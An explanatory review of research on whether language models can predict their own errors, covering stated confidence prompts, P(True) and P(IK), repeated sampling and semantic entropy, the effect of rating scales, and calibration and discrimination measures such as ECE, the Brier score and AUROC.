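# Can language models predict their own errors? Asking the model compared with reading its internal signals

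## What does it mean for a language model to predict its own errors?

Language models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so researchers have looked for ways to tell from the model itself which answers to distrust. The simplest way is to ask the model. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model writes "Sydney". The user then asks how likely this answer is to be right, and the model writes "90%". The capital is Canberra, so the model has made an error and failed to predict it. One such case proves little, because even when 90% is the right level of confidence, one answer in ten is wrong. Researchers therefore ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions, collect a confidence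 for each answer, and compare these with how often the answers are correct.

The "90%" is a *stated confidence*, the probability, grade or yes/no that a model writes when someone asks whether its answer is or will be right. *Monitoring accuracy* is how closely a model's predictions of its errors match the errors it makes. This differs from how many questions the model gets right. Cacioli (2026) points out in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* that a model that answers fewer questions correctly but flags its errors is often more useful than one that answers more correctly but doesn't flag its errors.

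People need such predictions to decide which answers to check. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that should write "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that the case goes to a clinician. Software can also use these predictions to withhold low-confidence answers (abstention) or send the question to another model (routing). *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) notes that all these schemes assume a model's stated confidence carries information about its capability on the particular question, and disputes that assumption.

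### Where a confidence could come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into *token probabilities*. The probability of token k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_k is the score of token k. The software samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Before applying the formula, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even.

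The model computes the scores through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each position in the text, and the next layer uses these hidden states to compute its own. Hidden states can contain information that doesn't appear in the written answer.

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "Canberra". The 0.6 is different from the written "90%" that states the model's confidence. The model generates "90%" token by token, like any other text, and nothing in how it works requires it to copy or use the 0.6. The 0.6 also isn't quite the probability that the answer is right, because it applies to one particular wording, and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer.

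Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers then adjust them towards answers that human raters prefer, a step known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that this step may be why models seldom express uncertainty, because the preferences are biased against answers that contain it. A confident tone may therefore be partly a matter of style. Many recent models are *reasoning models*, which write out their working before giving a final answer.

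### Monitoring, control and correction

The vocabulary for this comes from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a cognitive system into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. *Control* is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or ends an action. The paper compares monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A student who judges that they won't remember a word pair is monitoring, and a student who studies the pair longer because of that judgment is exercising control.

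A language model's stated confidence of 90% is evidence about monitoring, while withholding the answer or looking it up is control. Cacioli stresses that either can occur without the other. A system may have accurate information about its errors and not use it, or it may withdraw answers indiscriminately. So a model might predict its errors well when asked even if it never declines a question, or predict them badly even if it hedges every answer.

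Correcting an error is also part of control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework of cognitive abilities for testing AI, lists noticing errors under monitoring and fixing them under control. This separation has some experimental support. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how people and models revise their answers, and found that the step at which models fall short varies by task and by model. A failed revision is therefore weak evidence that the model could not tell its answer was wrong. Papers on language models often don't make this distinction. Liu and colleagues report that many of them use "metacognition", the psychologists' umbrella term for monitoring and control, for any reflection on an output followed by revision.

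Nelson and Narens's view of introspective reports also applies rather well to machines. They treated people as imperfect measuring devices of their own mental processes, and compared introspection to a telescope, which one can look through or examine for distortions. The distortions can be large: in one of Nelson's experiments, participants were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the coming test, but they recalled 49% of the items. On this approach, a stated confidence is behaviour that may or may not correlate with errors, and one can measure the correlation without settling whether anything like introspection produces the behaviour.

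### Before the answer or after it

A confidence judgement is *retrospective* if it is about an answer already given and *prospective* if it is about an answer still to come. Nelson and Narens drew this distinction for people, and added that even the different kinds of prospective judgement (how easy something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall) correlate only weakly with one another. There is no reason to expect a model's predictions before and after answering to be interchangeable either.

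A model that predicts its errors after answering can check its answer. Checking can be much easier than producing the answer. For example, multiplying two factors is easier than finding them from their product. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) ask for the prediction first because they want it to reflect whether the model knows the answer, not whether it can verify one. Routing also calls for prospective prediction, because it aims to choose a model before paying for an answer.

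With reasoning models, it is hard to separate predicting success from attempting the problem. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could solve given problems, and on mathematics the reasoning models often began solving them in their written reasoning before replying. Moran and Whiting call this a work-around. A user who only wants a reliable number may not mind, but asking first no longer saves computation, and the number is no longer a prediction made before the attempt.

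### Three levels of access

Methods for predicting a model's errors differ in the access they require. Some need only the model's text, so anyone can apply them through a chat window to any model, including one whose internals a company keeps private. One such method is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answer changes, which takes more computation but no further access.

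Other methods need token probabilities. A user who runs the model can always get them, but a user of a commercial model depends on the provider's programming interface (API), and providers differ. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Claude models had never returned them, that Google withdrew them from Gemini between versions 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 still supplied them. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), however, names GPT as an example of a model that does not supply them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, probably explains the disagreement. Users there got probabilities from several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, while other models returned an error message that reasoning models do not support them. Even where the request worked, users often received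 only the probability of the token the model had produced. Requesting the next most likely tokens as well, which is necessary for any method that compares the probabilities of two options, led to a server error.

The most demanding methods read a model's hidden states, usually by training a small classifier on them, called a probe. This requires the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and a machine that can run the model. *GENUINE* (2025), which proposes a method for estimating uncertainty, therefore treats hidden states as available only for open models, though a company can also inspect its own closed ones. Hardware also limits which models researchers can study. Yax and colleagues used ten open-weight models, each compressed to fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and left out very large models because they lacked the computing power. Much of the evidence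 about stated confidence concerns closed models, so outside researchers can't compare it with readings of the same models' hidden states.

The names for these levels vary. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them black-box, gray-box and white-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has no middle category and counts token probabilities as white-box, so a "white-box method" may not need hidden states.

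### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Its models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (another word for weights), and most were trained only to predict text, without human feedback. The numbers are now out of date, but researchers still use the two measures the study introduced.

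P(True) is retrospective. The model answers a question, then receives the question again with its own answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the label "(A)", rather than reading what it wrote next. Different wordings of the same answer are no longer a problem, because the probability is divided between two labels. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and was poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match how often the answers were right. Including twenty worked examples in the prompt improved it. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. However, models of every size were better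 at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, which is evidence against the idea that a model has a special advantage in judging its own work.

P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction made before the model answers, and the model has to be trained to make it. For each question, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model at temperature 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output unit, called a "value head", and trained the whole model together with it to predict these labels from the question alone. The model therefore learns to predict how often it will answer correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right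 about three times in four if it picked at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans.

The method worked well on trivia. The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model, which is the chance that a question the model could answer got a higher P(IK) than one it could not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
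|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia transferred only partly and unevenly to other subjects, and on story completion the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything. P(IK) responded sensibly to context, though. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, putting the relevant Wikipedia article before the question raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%.

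A model could score well on such a test without self-knowledge, because P(IK) might simply measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different text. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's average was therefore about 0.06 or 0.07 higher on the questions only it answered correctly than on those only the other did. This difference is small, and P(IK) may well have measured mostly general difficulty.

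Neither measure can be computed from text alone, since P(True) requires token probabilities and P(IK) requires the weights and a round of training. The study also looked briefly at models trained with human feedback. Their probabilities were badly calibrated, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this, but only someone who can see the probabilities can check the correction. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a verbal version of P(IK), training the model to state as a percentage how confidently it could answer. Early experiments showed no major gains, and they continued with the value head, though they thought the verbal approach would be worth revisiting.

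## How is a stated prediction of error obtained by prompting alone?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues saw no major gains from a verbal version of P(IK). By 2023 many researchers had little choice but to ask in words, because the companies behind the most widely used chatbots generally didn't supply token probabilities. Two papers from that year are the usual baselines. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models of the same period on eight datasets, including arithmetic, law and business ethics.

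The results concern calibration and *discrimination*. The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better. AUROC measures discrimination, the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A prompt can improve either calibration or discrimination without changing the other.

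### Numbers, named grades and several guesses

Researchers most often ask the model for a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model answered first, then received a prompt in a separate call that began "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100". The prompt then defined 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty. Software extracted the integer from the end of the reply and divided it by 100.

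The model can also give its probability in the same reply as the answer. Tian and colleagues tried both arrangements. For GPT-3.5 on the science questions, the ECE was 0.234 when the model wrote its guess and probability together and 0.340 when it gave the probability in a second turn. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, found that models sometimes gave no confidence when asked, and that the confidences they did give varied little. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict confidence from the question and answer.

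A model can also state its confidence as a phrase instead of a number. Tian and colleagues had the model choose from a list that ran from "Almost certain" through "Likely" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. The first used the probabilities that 123 people had assigned to the phrases in a social media survey. The second used how often the model was right with each phrase on a set of questions with known answers. If 60% of the answers marked "Likely" were right, "Likely" counted as 0.6 from then on. The second method adjusts for how the model uses the phrases, but it requires questions with known answers, so it goes beyond prompting alone.

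A prompt for several guesses begins "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct". The researchers take the guess with the highest probability as the answer and its probability as the confidence. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. The table gives GPT-4's ECE for each format, next to a baseline that used no stated confidence. For the baseline, the researchers drew ten answers and used the share of the most common one as the confidence.

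| Method (GPT-4) | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer in ten | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Named grade, values from the survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Named grade, values from measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidences are typically better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities, which they had to estimate by sampling, often by 50%. The table supports this for GPT-4, though on the science questions a single guess was hardly better than the baseline. For Claude 1 it was worse (0.265 against 0.216), and for Llama 2 the results were mixed. Asking for four guesses instead of one cut the error on the science questions by almost three quarters, but it did not help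 the model separate right answers from wrong ones there. Much of the gain seems to come from lower stated confidence overall, which improves calibration but does not help identify which answers to check.

The format can also change the answers themselves. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), GPT-3.5 got 80% right when Xiong and colleagues let it work step by step, and 23% when they asked for several guesses.

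### Asking before the answer

The simplest way to get a prediction before the model answers is to ask a yes/no question, such as "Can you solve this problem? Answer yes or no." Moran and Whiting used this kind of test. The researcher compares the reply with whether the model then succeeds. A single reply doesn't distinguish a model that would succeed 60% of the time from one that would succeed 99% of the time, since both should say "yes". Asking repeatedly and counting the yeses gives a finer measure. Tian and colleagues did this with a true/false question about an answer the model had already given. Letting a model withdraw an answer or pass a question on also produces a kind of yes/no prediction, but it involves control as well as monitoring.

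In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models write one numerical confidence before their reasoning and another after their answer, each between its own pair of tags. They argue that the two ratings estimate different quantities. If x is the question, z the written reasoning and ŷ the answer, the early rating estimates P(correct | x), and the late one estimates P(correct | x, z, ŷ). Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal early rating is 60% before every attempt, while the ideal late rating could be close to 100% after each success and close to 0% after each failure. An early rating can therefore only separate questions from one another, not good and bad attempts at the same question, however much self-knowledge the model has.

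For this reason, Finlay and colleagues trained the early rating to predict the model's success rate over many attempts and the late rating to predict the result of the single attempt. Because their models were trained for this format, their scores are weak evidence of what prompting alone would achieve. The distinction still applies to prompting, so two studies can correctly report different scores for the same model if one collects ratings before the attempt and the other after it.

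### Reasoning before rating

Xiong and colleagues began with a plain prompt: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." Averaged over the eight datasets, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551. GPT-3 had an ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.513, which means its stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

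They then had the models analyse the question step by step before answering and rating. For GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10 because accuracy rose from 28% to 80%, while the stated confidences stayed between 80% and 100%. The AUROC got worse, falling from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4 is an even clearer case, as it solved 93.6% of these problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidences gave no information about which 6.4% of the answers were wrong.

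Two variants are meant to make better use of the model's reasoning. In one, the model rates each step, and the researchers multiply the ratings, so that five steps at 95% give 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With GPT-3.5, this raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.72 on date problems but did not improve it on law questions. In the other, which Xiong and colleagues call self-probing, the researchers show the model the question and its answer in a fresh chat, ask "How likely is the above answer to be correct?", and have it give its reasoning before the number. No prompt was best in every case, but self-probing had the most consistent advantage with GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best with GPT-3.5.

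Tian and colleagues also found that written reasoning did not noticeably improve calibration, whether the model reasoned before its guess or just before its probability. But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did better than counterparts that don't on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. They were also better calibrated on knowledge questions, where the two kinds of model had similar accuracy, so higher accuracy can't fully explain the improvement there. The paper attributes the improvement to these models exploring alternatives and checking their answers, adjusting their confidence as they go.

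### Which of two answers is safer?

Models may struggle to choose between 85% and 90% confidence because little in their training text shows how to do it. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) have the model compare questions instead of stating a number. They show it two questions with its answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They pair each question with several others picked at random and record the model's choice for each pair.

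The researchers then need to turn wins into scores, the same problem as rating chess players. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives question i a positive score s_i and assumes that i beats j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). A question with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times in four. The researchers find the scores that make the observed choices most probable, penalizing extreme scores because the choices are noisy and sometimes circular. They then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

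Shrivastava and colleagues measured a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Across 14 multiple-choice datasets, having the model compare its confidence between questions, instead of stating a number for each, raised this score from 0.762 to 0.823 for Llama 3.1 405B and from 0.840 to 0.872 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only about 0.01 because its stated numbers were already good. Having GPT-4o reason in writing about each comparison lowered its score slightly, to 0.868, because it sometimes invented evidence for both answers. When GPT-4o judged which question was harder without seeing its answers, it still reached 0.819, so much of the score may reflect how hard the questions look.

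The method needs five to fifteen calls per question and a batch of questions to compare. Its scores only rank answers within a batch, because rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring answer 0 and the highest-scoring answer 1, even if every answer is right.

### Repeated sampling

One can also infer a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree, without asking for it. The temperature has to be above zero so that the answers can differ. Xiong and colleagues define the confidence in an answer as the fraction of samples that match it. With five samples from GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.730, compared with 0.564 for confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning. AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927 on the mathematics problems, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on a set of yes/no questions. This is probably because wrong calculations produce many different numbers,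 whereas wrong answers to a yes/no question are all the same.

Agreement can also be combined with stated confidence by weighting each sample by the confidence the model gave it. Xiong and colleagues recommend this, and for GPT-4 it improved the AUROC on five of six datasets. On the sixth, a set of mathematics problems, it reduced the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410. The average AUROC was the same with and without the weights.

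Counting matches is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. With sentences, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The researchers then compute the entropy of the groups, which is low when one meaning dominates and high when the answers scatter:

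SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates P(c) from token probabilities. A text-only version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in group c and performs about as well.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It writes "Sydney" three times, "It's Sydney" twice, "The capital is Sydney" once, "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" once and "Melbourne" once. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6 for Sydney, 0.3 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne. Simple agreement gives Sydney a confidence of 0.6. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90. If every wording counted as a different answer, the entropy would be 1.70, and almost half of it would come from phrasing. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, about 2.30.

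Entropy also accounts for the minority answers. If the other four samples had named four different cities, agreement on Sydney would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to about 1.23. But entropy is calculated for the whole question, not for a particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the user received "Sydney" or "Canberra".

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for a version of P(True). Semantic entropy can group samples incorrectly. When some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

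The compute needed for generation grows in proportion to the number of samples, so ten answers take about ten times as much as one. Grouping the answers adds more, because each new answer has to be compared, in both directions, with one member of every existing group. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if all agree and 45 if all differ. Xiong and colleagues found that the benefit levels off as samples are added. Training a model to state its own agreement rate would avoid the repeated calls.

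A more basic limitation is that sampling detects only errors that vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets arbitrary errors and does not help when a model has learned something false from its training data and repeats it every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on test sets whose only errors were self-consistent, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on sets whose only errors varied. The low scores follow almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy near zero and no right answer can have much less. Some right answers have more, so the method can do worse than guessing.

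P(True), which asks the model about its answer and reads a token probability, also performed worse on self-consistent errors but kept an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. Asking the model can therefore help detect errors that repeated sampling misses. Larger models within a family made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models grow.

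### One question, four methods

The Australian question shows how much the methods can disagree about a single model. The replies below are invented, but the studies above describe replies of each kind. The last column assumes that software accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 70%.

| Method | What the model writes | Recorded confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number after the answer | Sydney; 90 | 0.90 for Sydney | Accepts a wrong answer |
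| Four guesses | Sydney 0.55, Canberra 0.35, Melbourne 0.07, Perth 0.03 | 0.55 for Sydney | Flags a wrong answer |
| Reasoning first | Sydney is the largest city, but the seat of government is Canberra; 95 | 0.95 for Canberra | Accepts a right answer |
| Ten samples | Sydney six times, Canberra three times, Melbourne once | 0.60 for Sydney | Flags a wrong answer |

The 0.90 and the 0.95 concern different answers, because the reasoning changed the answer, so they do not conflict. A fair comparison of methods has to keep the answer the same, as Tan and colleagues did by always judging the model's main answer. Otherwise a prompt that only improves accuracy can appear to improve self-knowledge. The 0.90, the 0.55 and the 0.60 do disagree, since they concern the same answer. If the misconception were stronger and all ten samples read "Sydney", sampling would give 1.00 and would be the most misleading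 of the four.

### What the rating scale changes

Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidences were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and suggested that the models were imitating how people write about confidence. Newer models also repeat a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that rating. When two thirds of the answers have the same rating, a user can't use it to pick out the least certain of them to check.

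Dai and Wang then changed only the confidence scale, always telling the model that the lowest value meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. They scored the results with the M-ratio, which is a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, divided by a measure of how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence reflects all the available information.

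| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The scale of 0 to 20 was best for all seven models, including one that Dai and Wang added as a check. It also lowered the ECE, for example from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. The scale kept its advantage when they changed the temperature and wording, in the models where they tested this. For people, by contrast, five to seven categories work best.

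The direction of these effects is more believable than their exact size. Dai and Wang count confidence as high only if it exceeds 90% of the scale (95% in a second analysis). On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top grade passes, which probably partly explains why those scales did poorly, but not the gap between 0–20 and 0–100. The accuracy figures also suggest a problem with the grading or with how software extracted the answers, because GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the school mathematics problems, while GPT-4 solved 93.6% for Xiong and colleagues three years earlier.

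The models adapt only partly to unusual scales. On a scale of 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the replies stayed near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale of 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five in 77% of its replies. On a scale of 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies, depending on the model, fell clearly outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering on round numbers to how common those numbers are in training text. In Llama 4 Maverick, multiples of five held 92% of the probability among the most likely tokens on the 0 to 100 scale and 67% on the 0 to 20 scale, although they make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the values on both.

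Tone seems to matter less. Xiong and colleagues got nearly the same confidence levels whether the prompt opened with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". Dai and Wang found no real effect from asking GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster. The prompt's complexity can matter more. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) reports that very small models did better with simple prompts and large models with more complex ones.

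Liu and colleagues suggest that the method of obtaining confidence may be a significant source of the inconsistent results in this field. In the scale experiment, for example, Llama 4 Scout had a slightly higher M-ratio than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 0–100 scale, 0.76 against 0.74. But Gemini's M-ratio on the 0–20 scale was 0.79, so it would have come out ahead if one group of researchers had tested Scout on 0–100 and another had tested Gemini on 0–20.

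## How are such predictions scored against actual errors?

The ranking of models can depend on the measure as much as on the rating scale. Every measure uses a confidence s_i between 0 and 1 for each answer and an outcome c_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. But the measures reward different things and can produce different rankings even with only ten answers.

### Ten answers and two raters

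Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Two raters, which could be two prompts given to the same model, then assign each answer a confidence. Rater A gives every answer 0.6. Rater B gives 0.95 to five right answers and one wrong one, and 0.80 to one right answer and three wrong ones.

The ECE weights the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers by the size of the group:

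ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total number of answers. Rater A has one group, whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Rater B's upper group has an accuracy of 5/6, and its lower group has an accuracy of 1/4. Rater B's ECE is therefore 0.6 × |0.833 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.80| = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29.

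The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared distance between each confidence and its outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − c_i)²

For rater A, each right answer adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Rater B's average is about 0.29. Most of rater B's total comes from the four wrong answers, since a wrong answer rated 0.95 adds 0.90 and one rated 0.80 adds 0.64.

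AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ × P(s_right = s_wrong)

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. Rater A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. With rater B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the wrong answer in 1, and the two tie in 8. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or 0.79.

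| Rater | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.95 or 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| B relabelled: 5/6 or 1/4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

Rater B does worse on two of the three measures, but only its ratings help a user find the errors. A user who checks the four answers that rater B rated 0.80 finds three of the four mistakes. With rater A, the user has to pick four answers at random and finds 1.6 mistakes on average.

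The last row of the table shows B's scores after replacing 0.95 with 5/6 and 0.80 with 1/4. The ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.16, while the AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The example makes relabelling look better than it would in practice, because the new values come from the same ten answers used for scoring. In practice they have to come from other questions with known answers. Relabelling can repair poor calibration, but it can't help rater A, whose single value contains no information about which answers are wrong.

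Calibration still matters to anyone who reads the confidence scores as probabilities. Software that accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 70% would accept all ten of rater B's answers, including the mistakes. After the relabelling, it would hold back four answers, three of them wrong. AUROC can't detect this kind of failure. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is massively overconfident about the errors.

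A weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Fifteen groups are common, according to *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.55 to 20 answers, 15 of which are right, and 0.65 to another 20, 9 of which are right. If each confidence value has its own group, the ECE is 0.20. If one group covers everything between 0.5 and 0.7, the ECE is 0 because the two gaps cancel. Stated confidences usually take only a few values, so a researcher can avoid this cancellation by giving each value its own group.

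### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and it splits exactly into parts when all answers in a group have the same confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists, give the split, which comes from weather forecasting:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)²

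resolution = Σ (n_g / N) × (accuracy_g − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here a is the accuracy over all answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on a and is largest when a is 50%.

| Rater | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
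| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.129 | 0.082 | 0.24 | 0.288 |
| B relabelled | 0 | 0.082 | 0.24 | 0.158 |

Rater B gains 0.082 over rater A by separating right answers from wrong ones and loses 0.129 through overconfidence. Overconfidence can outweigh even perfect discrimination. Fleming and Lau describe a person who is right 60% of the time and assigns 90% to every right answer and 80% to every error. Her resolution is 0.24, the highest possible at that accuracy, but her Brier score is 0.262, worse than rater A's.

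The Brier score's main attraction is that it rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't improve the expected score by stating something other than her true belief. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything else makes the expected score worse. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the rater states s. The expected score is

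q × (1 − s)² + (1 − q) × s² = (s − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on s, so the expected score is lowest at s = q. If q is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 1 gives 0.40. The plain distance |s − c| is improper, though it looks as reasonable as the squared one. At the same q, stating 0.6 gives an expected distance of 0.48 and stating 1 gives 0.40, so a model trained on this score would learn to state certainty.

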